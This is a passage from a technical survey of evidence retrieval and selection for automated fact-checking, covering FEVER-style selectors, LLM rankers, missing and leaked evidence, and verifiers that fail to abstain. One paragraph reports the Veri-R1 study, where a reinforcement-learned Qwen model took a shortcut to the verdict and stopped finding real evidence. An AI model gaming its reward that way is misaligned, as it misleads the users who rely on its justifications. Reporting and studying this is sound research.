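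Fusion does not always outperform the better of the two methods it combines. Pavlíček and colleagues searched all 20.8 million passages of FEVER's Wikipedia snapshot for evidence on 128 claims from FEVER and its successor FEVER 2.0, whose claims were written to fool fact-checking systems. After the same reranking step, word matching returned complete annotated evidence for 86 claims, embeddings for 111 and fusion for 109.

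Another way to widen the search is to change the query. The system in *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) searches once with the claim and once with its negation, removes the overlap between the two sets of results, and ranks the rest by similarity to the claim. As written, the formula for removing the overlap keeps only sentences that exactly one search returned. Both searches would probably return the Acme founder passage, so the formula would discard it instead of keeping one copy.

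### Reading the claim and the passage together

An embedding model processes the claim and each passage separately, so it can encode every stored passage in advance, but it never compares the two texts word by word. A cross-encoder takes the claim and one passage as a single input and outputs a relevance score. It can account for how the words relate, such as whether a passage is about Acme's founder or one of its customers.

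A cross-encoder has to run again for every pair of claim and passage, which is impractical for 20.8 million passages, so systems use it to rerank a shortlist. In the set-up Pavlíček and colleagues tested, the shortlist usually has at most 40 passages. The cross-encoder processes each one with its page title, and the verifier receives no more than eight.

A cross-encoder can't recover a passage that isn't on the shortlist. It also scores each passage without considering the others, so "Alder is a city in France" still looks like a distractor next to the Acme claim, however closely the model compares the two.

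An entity graph can add passages to the shortlist. Software extracts people, places and organisations from the store, along with the relations that link them, and the search follows these links from the names in the claim. Pavlíček and colleagues allow paths of up to two links. The path from Acme to Mira to Alder would add the founder and birthplace passages. The country passage is three links from Acme but only one from France, which the claim also names. In a graph of all Wikipedia, though, France would link to a vast number of places.

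The cross-encoder still ranks the longer shortlist, so it may not select passages from the graph. In a test on 293 claims, adding the graph did not change any selections. The stores in that test were so small that ordinary search already found nearly everything, and the researchers did not build a graph for the full collections.

### Training on annotated sentences and sampled negatives

A selector of this kind learns from examples of evidence and non-evidence. UNC-NLP, which won the 2018 FEVER competition, used a neural network to compare the claim with every sentence on the retrieved pages. According to the system description Thorne and colleagues published, its developers treated the annotated evidence as positive examples and all other sentences as negative ones, and gradually changed how they sampled the negatives during training.

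How training sentences are sampled matters because most sentences are not evidence. In Malon's training data, which paired each claim with its five closest sentences, labeling every sentence neutral gave 93% accuracy. ESIM learned to do this until Malon gave the classes equal weight. According to a review by Bekoulis and colleagues, Athene's developers, who placed third in 2018, drew five random negatives from the pages that contained the evidence. Sentences from the same page share its topic, so a selector can't separate them from the evidence by topic alone.

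The training itself usually takes one of two forms. Pointwise training treats each sentence as a yes-or-no question. If the model gives a sentence probability *p* of being evidence, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is −log *p* for an annotated sentence and −log(1 − *p*) for a negative. Pairwise training compares an annotated sentence with a negative and requires the first to score higher by some margin *m*:

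loss = max(0, *m* − score of annotated sentence + score of negative)

Bekoulis and colleagues found that no version was consistently better across the literature. In one study, recall differed little, while in another the pointwise version did better on development data and worse on test data.

Some developers train the selector on hard negatives, the negatives with the highest loss under the current model. This concentrates training on convincing distractors, but it can also teach the model mistakes, because FEVER's annotators left out many valid evidence sentences and training treats those as negatives. A good selector would score these sentences highly, so they are likely to be among the hard negatives. More training data is not always better. In *Understanding the Impact of Evidence-Aware Sentence Selection for Fact Checking*, Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis (2021) trained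 their selector on only a subset of the examples and reported the best FEVER score of any model at the time. Selectors may also learn to find supporting evidence better than refuting evidence, so *Robust Information Retrieval for False Claims with Distracting Entities* (2021) counts the misses for each separately.

Training on annotated sets helps with claims like the Acme one, because each sentence in a set of three counts as a positive example even though none is sufficient alone. The selector can therefore learn to give partial evidence high scores, but if it scores sentences separately, it can't identify which ones belong together.

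*BEVERS* (DeHaven and Scott, 2023) adds some of this missing context by following hyperlinks. It first scores sentences one at a time, then retrieves the pages that the best sentences link to and scores the sentences on those pages. A linked sentence's final score is its own score multiplied by that of the sentence that led to it. If the birthplace passage scores 0.6 and links to Alder's page, where the country passage scores 0.5, the country passage's final score is 0.3.

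The multiplication keeps weak linked sentences from pushing out good ones. Adding linked pages lowered recall without it, but with it the share of FEVER development claims with complete evidence in the top five rose from 92.0% to 94.4%. Athene had reached 87.1% on the same data. For the Acme claim, the method works only if the first round ranks the birthplace passage highly.

### From similarity to usefulness

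Annotated sentences are not always the ones that most help a particular verifier. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Relevance to Utility*, trained a selector, the feedback-based evidence retriever (FER), to take the verifier's response into account. One BERT model first reduces the sentences on the retrieved pages to the 25 most relevant. A second takes the claim and all 25 sentences as a single input and estimates which are evidence, so its score for one sentence can depend on the others.

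FER's training combines the pointwise loss with a second term, which uses a verifier that has already finished its own training:

utility loss = probability of the correct verdict with the reference evidence − probability of the correct verdict with the selected sentences

If the verifier gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.9 with the reference evidence but only 0.6 with the selected sentences, the utility loss is 0.3. A distractor that misleads the verifier increases the loss, however closely it resembles the claim, while a redundant sentence that doesn't affect the verifier leaves the loss unchanged.

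On FEVER's test set, FER had 79.4% precision and 78.3% recall. KGAT, a 2020 system that ranks sentences by relevance, had 25.2% precision and 87.5% recall. FER's F1 was 78.8, compared with 63.7 for the previous best system in the comparison. FER still scored 76.1 without the utility loss, so most of the improvement did not come from the feedback. Adding this loss raised precision by 7.5 points and lowered recall by 2.5.

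The effect on verdicts was smaller. Zhang and colleagues gave FER's selections to five existing verifiers, whose FEVER scores rose by 0.2 to 2.9 points compared with using their original evidence. KGAT, the strongest of the five, gained the least. FER's selections also changed with the verifier that supplied the feedback, so which sentences count as useful depends partly on the verifier. Feedback from KGAT produced 84.4% precision and 76.0% recall, while feedback from GAT, a related model, produced 77.9% and 79.5%.

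A verifier can also reach the correct verdict without relying on real evidence, so a selector that learns only from its verdicts may stop looking for that evidence. *Veri-R1* (2025) reports a similar problem in a language model trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers included a reward for selecting the right evidence, and evidence quality improved steadily. When they removed another part of the reward, called the validity weight, a Qwen model's coverage of the reference evidence fell sharply after sixty training steps. They concluded that the model had found a shortcut to the verdict.

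Newer methods test whether evidence is useful while checking the claim, so they don't need annotated evidence. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), a language model judges the claim several times with the retrieved evidence and several times without it. The system uses the evidence only if it makes the verdicts more consistent. For example, it would keep evidence that changed the verdicts from a six-to-four split to a nine-to-one split. However, a persuasive distractor could make the model choose the same wrong verdict more often, and the system would then keep it.

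*MiniVer-V* (2026), which checks claims in short videos, aims to select a minimal set of evidence. It adds pieces of evidence until a language model judges them sufficient with confidence above 0.8, then removes any that are unnecessary. The selected evidence may be insufficient if the model's confidence is unreliable.

### Choosing with language models

Large language models can consider many candidate sentences together without special training. Alt and colleagues compared these models with older methods on 1,000 claims, 400 from FEVER, 400 from HoVer and 200 from WiCE. HoVer's claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. According to *Natural Logic-guided Autoregressive Multi-hop Document Retrieval for Fact Verification* (2022), 46% of them require two steps, 36% three and 18% four. WiCE pairs statements from Wikipedia with evidence from other web pages. Each claim came with candidate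 sentences, on average 13 for FEVER, 34 for HoVer and 42 for WiCE, so the experiment tests selection without searching a large collection.

Alt and colleagues tested some methods in both one-shot and incremental versions. A one-shot method ranks all the candidates in a single pass. An incremental method chooses one sentence at a time, taking the earlier choices into account. The incremental language model method gives the model a new prompt at each step, which lists the sentences chosen so far and asks for the one that adds the clearest evidence. The incremental embedding method averages the vectors of the chosen sentences with that of each remaining candidate, then picks the candidate whose average is closest to the claim.

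The table gives the average of their rank-based score, which is 1 when no unnecessary sentence is ranked ahead of a needed one. The last three columns group claims by the minimum number of sentences needed.

| Method | All claims | One sentence | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI scoring, one-shot | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Embedding similarity, one-shot | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
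| Embedding similarity, incremental | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| ReasonRank-7B, one-shot | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o, one-shot | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o, incremental | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-235B, one-shot | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-235B, incremental | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

ReasonRank-7B, a smaller language model trained specifically to rank passages, came close to one-shot GPT-4o overall but fell further behind on claims that need three or more evidence sentences.

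Choosing incrementally helped GPT-4o most on claims that need several sentences, where earlier choices should matter. With the Acme claim, once the model chooses the founder passage, the prompt includes the name Mira. This makes the birthplace passage's connection to the evidence obvious, and that passage supplies the name Alder for the next step. A one-shot model can make the same connections, but it must do so while ordering the whole list.

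The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. Under the one-shot prompt, sentences must provide evidence "without requiring inference", which counts against the country passage. The incremental prompt applies that condition only to the first choice. Each later sentence must relate directly to the claim in combination with those already chosen.

Even the incremental method can select redundant sentences. One WiCE claim is that a national service scheme began in 1951 and remained in force until 1959. Sentence 9 mentions the act of 1951, sentence 14 the first call-up notice that year, and sentence 18 the decision to end call-ups in 1959. Sentence 18 and either of the other two are enough to verify the claim. Incremental GPT-4o chose 9, then 14, then another sentence, then 18. It therefore needed four sentences, while one-shot GPT-4o needed five, embedding similarity eight and NLI scoring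 fourteen.

NLI models score poorly because they learn to detect whether a passage establishes or rules out a claim. "Mira founded Acme" does neither for the claim that Acme's founder was born in France, so its correct label is neutral. The birthplace and country passages are also neutral, as is every irrelevant sentence in the store. Correct NLI labels therefore provide little basis for ranking partial evidence above distractors. Alt and colleagues similarly attribute the poor results to the models giving partly supporting sentences scores too close to those of neutral ones. Embedding similarity does better because partial evidence usually shares some of the claim's content.

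Giving the NLI model several sentences at once lowered its overall score from 0.31 to 0.29, a drop that Alt and colleagues attribute to its training on single pairs of texts. Selectors from the FEVER competitions often had the same architecture as NLI models, but their developers trained them to recognise annotated evidence, including sentences that are insufficient alone. NLI models' weakness as selectors therefore comes more from the labels they are trained on than from their architecture.

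Alt and colleagues also tried the incremental method with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They used half the data to save money. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88 and the smaller o3-mini 0.87, against 0.83 for GPT-4o on the same claims. These scores can't be fairly compared with GPT-4o's 0.75 on the full set, because this half was evidently easier. A reasoning version of Qwen3 scored only 0.63, mainly because it often discussed the sentences at length without choosing one, and the program then fell back on the order in which the sentences appeared. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of the limits of current ones.

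### Searching with questions

Choosing sentences incrementally works only if the needed ones are already in the candidate pool. If the first search for the Acme claim misses the country passage, ranking cannot recover it, so the system has to search again with a query other than the claim.

HerO 2, the system that Yoon and colleagues entered in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, replaces the query with an imaginary fact-checking article before the first search. A language model writes the article about the claim, and the system looks for documents with similar embeddings. The article is longer than the claim and contains words that a real fact-check might use. But a model with no information about Mira from its training would have to omit the founder's name or invent one, and an invented name could lead the search to irrelevant documents.

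HerO 2 also generates questions, but only after retrieval. Summarising the documents lowered evidence recall from 0.522 to 0.487, and rewriting the summaries as answers raised it to 0.556.

In other systems, questions guide the search itself. Malon (2024), in *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web*, describes Papelo's entry in the 2024 AVeriTeC competition, which follows these steps:

1. A small language model turns the claim into a first question.
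2. The system sends the claim and question to Google, and GPT-4o picks the best of the top ten results.
3. The program finds the text on that page that matches Google's snippet and takes a window of five sentences around it.
4. GPT-4o answers the question from those five sentences.
5. If the answers so far don't settle the claim, GPT-4o asks another question and the search repeats.

For the Acme claim, the questions might be who founded Acme, where Mira was born and which country Alder is in. Each of the last two needs a name from the previous answer. On 200 development claims, label accuracy was 75.0% with follow-up questions and 70.5% when GPT-4o wrote all the questions at the start, a difference of nine claims. The competition's evidence score improved much more, from 0.340 to 0.495, but it depended heavily on the number and wording of the answers. Without extra paraphrased questions to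 bring the total to five, the score fell to 0.225, while accuracy hardly changed.

The five-sentence window also helped. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 70.5% when it answered from Google's snippets alone. It was 73.5% when the model read the snippets from all ten results instead of choosing one page.

Pavlíček and colleagues built four simplified versions of such search procedures, which differ in when the language model decides what to look for:

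- **The gate** searches with the claim, then asks the model whether the evidence is sufficient and what is missing. If it has the founder and birthplace passages, it can ask which country Alder is in.
- **The ledger** has the model write up to three questions in advance, then allows one follow-up search for each question that remains open. A chain of three facts may be too long if the first round finds only the founder's name.
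- **The dependency controller** plans up to four steps and inserts each answer into the next query. It must find the name Mira, with a quotation from a source, before it can search for her birthplace.
- **The tool agent** chooses freely among search methods, reading and reranking, with at most six searches per claim.

A passage found with a follow-up question may still not reach the verifier, because the gate and the ledger rank all the candidates again after every search by their relevance to the original claim. The country passage may answer the question about Alder but be replaced by a sentence about another French-born founder. New results can also displace a needed passage from an earlier round. The dependency controller reduces this risk by keeping the passages in a completed chain together.

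On the 128 Wikipedia claims, a single search with fusion delivered complete evidence for 109. The gate raised this to 110 and the ledger to 112, but both required more calls to the language model. Most FEVER claims need only one sentence of evidence, so follow-up questions had few chances to help. The agent found all the evidence the annotators had recorded for 98 claims, but it left part of that evidence out of its final selection for 13 of them, so it delivered complete evidence for only 85.

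## Missed evidence and the verdicts given without it

Dropping evidence from the final selection, as the tool agent did for some claims, is only one way to miss it. Systems can also lose evidence before the search begins, during the search, or when they cut a passage down to an extract. Where the loss happens affects which verdict is likely to follow:

- **The store does not contain the evidence.** FEVER's copy of Wikipedia dates from June 2017, so it cannot show who won the 2018 football World Cup. A careful verifier answers NEI. That is correct for this store, although anyone with a newer encyclopedia could settle the claim.
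- **Retrieval does not return it.** If the search for the Acme claim misses the passage about Alder, the verifier has the founder's birthplace but not the country. NEI is again the sensible answer, but this time it is the wrong label, because the store supports the claim.
- **Selection cuts it.** For the FEVER claim "Johnny Galecki only acted in NBC shows", one selector had the actor's own page in its candidate pool but chose five sentences from other pages. A selection like this usually leads to NEI, or to a wrong decision if one of the sentences looks like evidence.
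- **The extract omits a qualifier or a neighbouring sentence.** Another FEVER claim is that Arthur Jeffrey Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 2005. The evidence gives the year as 1935. Without the words "in 1935", the sentence agrees with the claim on everything it still covers, so the likely mistake is "supported".

A trimmed extract is the hardest of these losses to notice because the remaining text still looks like evidence. Evidence scores can also fail to detect it. Pavlíček and colleagues trace missing evidence to the store, the candidate pool or the selection step, but they trace AVeriTeC's web documents only at the page level, so a system that selected the wrong paragraph from the right page would count as having found the evidence.

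### Gaps in the store

All 128 Wikipedia claims that Pavlíček and colleagues traced had complete evidence somewhere in FEVER's store. Among the AVeriTeC claims they traced, 99 had annotations that cite web pages. Only 39 of these had every cited page in the claim's archived collection, and 33 had none. The organisers of the 2025 competition added the annotators' sources to their store, but the collections for these training-set claims evidently lacked many of them. Other pages may report the same facts, so a claim may still be checkable when a cited page is missing.

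For less prominent subjects, the gaps are larger. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in each new article. In a random sample of 1,000 articles, only 567 of the subjects had a Wikipedia page. A second language model checked up to ten claims from each of those articles against the subject's page. It judged 68.4% of the claims supported and 1.2% refuted, and left 30.5% undecided.

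The share of undecided claims rose from 4% for subjects one link away from Bush, the starting point, to 43% for subjects six links away, while the share of refuted claims never exceeded 2%. The decline in the share of supported claims therefore came mostly from claims that could not be settled using Wikipedia.

A larger store helps only partly. Saeed and Razniewski searched 133 selected websites for the 433 sampled subjects that Wikipedia lacked and found usable pages for 311 of them, but 41.8% of the claims remained undecided. They searched only by the subject's name and kept at most three pages, so some of the missing evidence may have been on pages the search did not return. Readers cannot tell from an NEI verdict alone whether the store lacked the evidence or the search failed to find it.

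### Why false claims are harder to check

False claims often name entities, such as people or organisations, that their evidence is not about, which is less common in true claims. Mingwen Dong and colleagues measured this difference in *Robust Information Retrieval for False Claims with Distracting Entities*. They took FEVER claims that mention at least two entities and checked whether any of those entities were directly linked in Wikidata, a database of facts about entities and their relations. There was no direct link for 77% of the refuted claims, compared with 58% of the supported ones.

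For example, the sentence that refutes the Galecki claim lists his roles in *Roseanne*, an ABC sitcom, and *The Big Bang Theory*, a CBS one, but never mentions NBC. A BERT selector trained on supported and refuted claims together chose two sentences about *The Tonight Show*, one about an NBC miniseries, one about a horror film and one about *The Tonight Show Starring Johnny Carson*. None of the five mentions Galecki. The word "NBC" biased the selection towards the network, and "Johnny" may have contributed to the choice of the Carson sentence.

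On a development set with equal numbers of refuted and supported claims, this selector missed the evidence for 330 refuted claims and 205 supported ones, meaning that none of the five sentences it chose was annotated as evidence. Dong and colleagues had added the annotated pages to the candidate pool, so the right sentences were always available to the selector.

Besides distracting names, an imbalance in the training data could explain why the selector missed more evidence for refuted claims. It was trained on 80,035 supported claims and only 29,775 refuted ones. But the imbalance cannot explain why the earlier page search also missed more refuted claims than supported ones, by 147 to 82, because that search looks up phrases from the claim in Wikipedia and does not learn from the training data.

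To test the effect of distracting names more directly, Dong and colleagues turned true claims into 1,102 synthetic claims meant to be false by replacing the second entity with another of the same kind. Recall was 0.688 on these claims, compared with 0.919 on the original development set. Adding 7,456 similar claims to the training data raised recall on the synthetic claims to 0.813. On the original claims, the same training only reduced the misses for refuted claims from 330 to 308. Part of the gain on the synthetic claims probably came from the model learning how they were made, since the misleading name was always the second one. In a sample of 100 synthetic claims, only 73 were false, while 5 were true and 22 were hard to judge.

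### Searching for support and refutation separately

Dong and colleagues also trained one selector only on supported claims and another only on refuted ones, then merged their rankings by confidence. This worked better on the original claims, missing the evidence for 241 refuted claims and 112 supported ones. Recall on the synthetic claims was 0.767. Used alone, the selector trained on supported claims missed the evidence for 542 refuted claims, and the one trained on refuted claims missed it for 808 supported ones. Supporting evidence apparently resembles a claim in different ways than refuting evidence does.

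These methods lost most of their advantage when the system had to find the pages itself. On FEVER's hidden test set, training with synthetic claims raised recall from 0.868 to 0.872 and the FEVER score from 0.656 to 0.658.

The exact counts from 2021 are a poor guide to how often current selectors make this mistake, because a language model that reads the candidates can work out that Galecki's work for other networks is relevant. The first search may still miss evidence, since keyword and embedding searches usually start from the wording of the claim, and a false claim may misdirect them.

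The more recent system in *Contradiction to Consensus* tries to solve this problem by searching with both the claim and its negation. The negated claim should resemble the refuting evidence more closely than the original does, but negating a claim does not add a name that is missing from it. "Johnny Galecki has not only acted in NBC shows" still mentions NBC but not ABC or CBS, so it does not direct the search to either of those networks.

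The language model that wrote the negations also made mistakes. It turned "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine" into a claim that a surplus decreases it, but the two could both be true. It also turned a claim that 5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight into a claim that 95% is not, which restates the original.

The second search's effect on verdicts depended on the source of the evidence. On AVeriTeC claims with evidence from Google, all five language models became more accurate, by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points. With evidence from Wikipedia, three of the five became less accurate, by 2.4 to 3.9 points. The comparison covers only verdicts, so it does not show whether the second search found more refuting evidence. Some of the improvement with Google may have come from published fact-checks, because the system did not limit publication dates and searching for the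 opposite of a false claim is a good way to find an article that has already debunked it.

### What search snippets leave out

Many systems for checking real claims have used the short snippets that search engines show under each result as evidence. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me More Details*, tested whether these snippets contain enough information to reach a verdict. They translated 100 claims into English from XFact, a dataset of real claims in 25 languages. Student annotators who knew the correct verdict found enough information to reach it in 46% of the snippets and 82% of the source documents.

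A second group of students chose the verdicts themselves from seven labels. They were right 40% of the time with the snippets and 71% with the full documents. One claim in the dataset, which had circulated on Arabic social media, was about mRNA vaccines. Its snippet leaves out deaths after vaccination, and someone reading only the snippet would judge the claim true. According to the full document, no deaths were reported in the vaccine trials or in countries that had been vaccinating for more than three months, so the claim is false.

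When sentence selection leaves out needed evidence from a retrieved document, the short extract can lead to a confident wrong verdict instead of an abstention. The reader has no sign that anything is missing. If retrieval had missed the whole document, the reader would at least have less text that seems to settle the matter.

One remedy is to include the sentences around the snippet. Malon's competition system used a five-sentence window, which improved its accuracy. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, adding six surrounding sentences to their best selection from the snippets raised a verifier's F1 only slightly, from 40.9 to 41.7. Selecting sentences from the whole document gave an F1 of 46.0. The missing information is often elsewhere on the page, since only about half of the useful sentences were in three consecutive paragraphs.

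Full documents are more likely than snippets to contain the evidence, but they also make selection harder, and a weak selector will still discard most of it. The annotators found that 78% of the documents were not directly related to the claim, while 37% of the snippets contained irrelevant information. In another test, annotators marked the sentences that could verify each of 100 claims. Choosing the five sentences with the highest TF-IDF similarity to the claim recovered 8% of the marked sentences, and choosing fifteen recovered 49%. The selector that Hu and colleagues trained together with their verifier recovered 34%, and 23% of the sentences it chose had been marked.

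### When nobody has refuted the claim yet

Better search cannot find a refutation that nobody has written. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) argue that new misinformation normally has no such refutation. Their main example is the false claim that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. Reliable sources would probably have reported this if it were true, but nobody had a reason to publish a statement that vaccine production would not kill the sharks.

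Fact-checkers refuted the claim by examining where it came from. They found that it had no basis because it relied on the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, which companies harvest from sharks. An article about squalene is not enough to refute the claim, because the reader also needs to know that the claim depends on this assumption.

Glockner and colleagues call this additional knowledge a source guarantee, which means being sure that a piece of evidence is, or refers to, what the claim was based on. They contrast it with global counter-evidence, which makes the claim impossible wherever it came from. For example, official income statistics can refute a claim about which group gained most in the 1980s, regardless of who made it or why.

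Systems that compare only the content of the claim and the evidence can use global counter-evidence, but they cannot provide a source guarantee. The problem is circular, because the system would have to know that the claim distorts a particular document before it could use that document to show the distortion.

To see how often this matters, Glockner and colleagues examined 100 false or misleading claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes. They set aside 25 that required, for example, detecting a manipulated image, and classified how the fact-checkers had refuted the other 75:

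| How fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Showed that its source or reasoning did not support it | 35 | 46.7% |
| Found global counter-evidence | 20 | 26.7% |
| Traced it to a source that was not credible, such as satire | 14 | 18.7% |
| Found no trusted evidence for it | 5 | 6.7% |
| Relied entirely on expert statements | 1 | 1.3% |

Even a claim that looks like simple statistics may have no direct counter-evidence. One claim gave illiteracy rates of 90% for rural women in Morocco and 55% for all Moroccan women. The fact-checkers could not find comparable official figures. They refuted the claim because it relied on a ten-year-old report from the United States Agency for International Development.

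The sample is small, and both websites focus mainly on claims from English-speaking countries. The 27% figure is also not a limit for every automated system. A system that traces a claim to its original document and compares the two could follow some of the fact-checkers' steps. AVeriTeC's annotators recorded these steps as questions, so its reference evidence can include a claim's source as well as facts that contradict the claim. The argument applies most strongly to systems that search only for text resembling the claim or its opposite. For the shark claim, such a system would have no good basis for any verdict except NEI, although fact-checkers rated it false.

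### What leaks when the search finds a fact-check

A fact-check published online supplies the refutation that was missing when the claim first circulated. A system tested on an old claim can find that fact-check and appear to have solved the much harder problem of refuting the claim without it. Glockner and colleagues call evidence "leaked" if it became available only after someone had verified the claim.

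They looked for leaks in MultiFC, a collection of claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with Google search results. Using patterns in web addresses and telltale phrases, they found leaked evidence for 69.7% of its 16,244 misinformation claims. They then read the evidence for 100 of the remaining claims and found leaks for 32 of them. If that rate held for the rest, more than three-quarters of the misinformation claims would have leaked evidence. Only 15 of the 100 claims had any refuting evidence that did not come from a fact-check.

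Blocking fact-checking websites does not keep all verdicts out of the search results, because other pages repeat their conclusions. For a claim that the country singer Merle Haggard had left his estate to an LGBT group, one search result was a Pinterest page describing the story as fake news.

Models trained on this data learn to exploit the leaks. Glockner and colleagues trained BERT to predict PolitiFact's ratings from the titles and text of the search results, without the claims. It had an F1 of 59.2 for claims with leaked evidence and 23.0 for the rest. The two groups have different proportions of each rating, but the researchers confirmed the effect by testing the model on the same claims with leaked and unleaked evidence. A model that depends on words such as "hoax" in the search results will be of little use for a claim that nobody has checked.

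Glockner and colleagues also surveyed 16 datasets and found that none of those with real misinformation had evidence that was both sufficient and free of leaks. Schlichtkrull and colleagues designed AVeriTeC the following year with this problem in mind, and limited its evidence to pages published before the claim. Hu and colleagues removed later pages from their extended version of XFact.

Leaked evidence is a problem only when a test is meant to measure how well a system handles new claims. People often repeat claims that fact-checkers have already examined, and a system that finds the earlier article is useful in those cases. But a score that depends on finding such articles does not show how well the system would handle a rumour that no one has checked yet.

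### Trained verifiers and trimmed evidence

A verifier that detects missing evidence can limit the damage by abstaining. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) tested whether the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT could do this. They trained each model on FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC, a dataset based on factual edits to Wikipedia. Then, for claims that all three models had judged correctly with complete evidence, they removed either a whole sentence or an optional phrase, such as a date or an adverb, from the evidence. The uranium example above comes from this work.

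Human annotators judged whether the evidence left after the cut was still sufficient. Of 1,000 cases where all three models had kept their original verdict, annotators judged the evidence insufficient in 430. Of another 1,000 cases where all three had changed their answer to not enough information (NEI), annotators agreed in 972. In these samples, the models erred far more often by keeping a verdict than by abstaining.

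The 430 cases include 69% of those in which the researchers removed a whole sentence (275 of 400) and 26% of those in which they removed a phrase (155 of 600). Results were worst on HoVer, whose claims combine facts from several articles. The remaining evidence there was insufficient in 156 of 200 cases with a missing sentence. These verifiers often treated part of a chain of evidence as the whole chain, so an incomplete selection could easily produce a confident verdict. The percentages are not general error rates, because the researchers had grouped the cases by how the models answered.

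The type of missing phrase also mattered. The models detected 63% of the gaps left by missing dates but only 21% of those left by missing adverbial modifiers. For example, one FEVER claim is that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" the screenplay for *Natural Born Killers*. Without the word "heavily", the evidence still shows that he revised the screenplay, which is nearly the whole claim.

Atanasova and colleagues looked for reasons why the models failed to notice:

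- **Shared words.** One claim is that Atlantic Records originally released Celine Dion's album *Unison*. The remaining evidence gave only the original release date, but BERT answered "supported". The claim and the evidence share the album's name and the words "originally released".
- **Patterns in the claims.** When BERT received only the HoVer claims, with no evidence at all, it still failed to abstain in 36% of cases. The figure was below 4% for FEVER and VitaminC, so this habit cannot explain most of the errors on those datasets.
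- **Knowledge from training.** RoBERTa refuted the claim that *The Times* is a website without receiving any evidence. It may have relied on an association between the name and a newspaper.

To address this, the researchers trained the models on evidence with gaps. A program removed parts of the evidence from existing training examples. If the two other models both classified the remaining evidence as insufficient, it became a new training example labeled NEI. The researchers also added a distractor to some complete evidence and kept the original label, to teach the model that extra text need not change the verdict. The distractor alone became another NEI example. None of these examples required new human annotation.

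The largest improvement in the paper's detailed results was for BERT on HoVer, whose F1 for recognising insufficient evidence rose 16.8 points, from 58.2 to 75.0. The abstract gives the maximum gain as 17.8 points, and the main text gives 17.2. On the ordinary test sets, F1 for the verdict rose by up to 2.6 points. The smaller gain makes sense because those tests give the verifier the reference evidence, so being better at detecting missing evidence helps less often.

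For verifiers like the FEVER models, a search that returns entirely wrong evidence is less dangerous than one that misses only a piece of the right evidence. When given evidence from a different claim with similar wording, these models abstained in 82% to 85% of cases before the additional training and 88% to 95% after it.

### Language models with insufficient evidence

Large language models were trained on far more text than these earlier verifiers, which gives them more ways to reach a verdict without evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues tested this in their comparison of single judges with a multi-role procedure. They replaced all the annotated evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims with passages that annotators had written for other claims on related topics. The systems, which used Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, should normally have abstained, but they still gave a decided verdict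 on 7% to 14% of the claims.

Some of these verdicts may have been correct. A passage written for another claim can happen to be relevant, and the model may have memorized the facts or even the original fact-check, so Pavlíček and colleagues do not count every decision as an error. But if the verdict came from memorized information, the passages shown to the user did not justify it, and the user cannot check it.

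With the annotated evidence restored, the same models had the opposite problem and answered NEI too often. Only 45 of the 300 claims had that label, but the 9-billion-parameter judge gave it 93 times and the 27-billion-parameter judge 151 times. The larger judge correctly recognised 44 of the 105 supported claims, compared with 72 for the smaller one. Its verdicts other than NEI were somewhat more accurate, at 81% compared with 75%, but it gave so few of them that it was right on fewer claims overall, 156 compared with 186.

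Research on question answering has found a different relationship with model size. Pavlíček and colleagues report that, in a study by Joren and colleagues, large models tended to answer when the context was insufficient, while small models abstained or made mistakes even when it was sufficient. The two results may be compatible, because a model with 27 billion parameters is small compared with leading commercial models. The judges in the November 2026 experiment also ran with their reasoning mode switched off. Neither study supports a simple rule that larger models are better at recognising when evidence is missing.

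In another test, on political claims, researchers gave models access to summaries of fact-checks and counted the evidence as sufficient if the search returned the summary that matched the claim (*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, 2025). The models were supposed to abstain when the search missed that summary, but they often rated the claim anyway. Overall, they rated about 90% of all claims.

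The search had found the matching summary in most cases, so that figure is not a failure rate. It does show how a model can appear accurate without being good at abstaining. If evidence is nearly always sufficient, never abstaining is usually the right choice. AVeriTeC has a similar weakness, since few claims in the 2025 competition had the label NEI. Pavlíček and colleagues note that no system in that competition scored above 0.1 on those claims. The score also requires the right evidence, so the low results are not due only to a reluctance to abstain.

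Another mistake is to treat a lack of evidence as refutation. Suppose the claim is that a scientist won an award, and the scientist's encyclopedia page does not mention it. The claim may be false, or the page may be incomplete. Saeed and Razniewski had their judge, the small model GPT-4.1 nano, label a claim "refuted" if the evidence contradicted it and "insufficient" if the evidence did not address it.

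Separate labels did not prevent every error. A human annotator checked 99 of the judge's decisions on Wikipedia evidence, 33 for each label, and chose "refuted" for only 24 of the 99. So at least nine of the judge's 33 refutations were wrong in the annotator's view. Some of these claims were presumably supported, because the annotator chose "supported" more often than the judge did, but the annotator also chose "insufficient" more often, 38 times rather than 33.

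The right verdict when no relevant evidence is found depends partly on the task. FEVER's rules require NEI when the evidence does not address the claim. Professional fact-checkers sometimes reject the claim instead, as they did with the 5 claims in the table above, because no trusted evidence supported them. They base this conclusion on a deliberate search of the places where evidence should have appeared. An automated system could justify the same conclusion only by showing that its search was equally thorough, and it cannot show that from five selected sentences.

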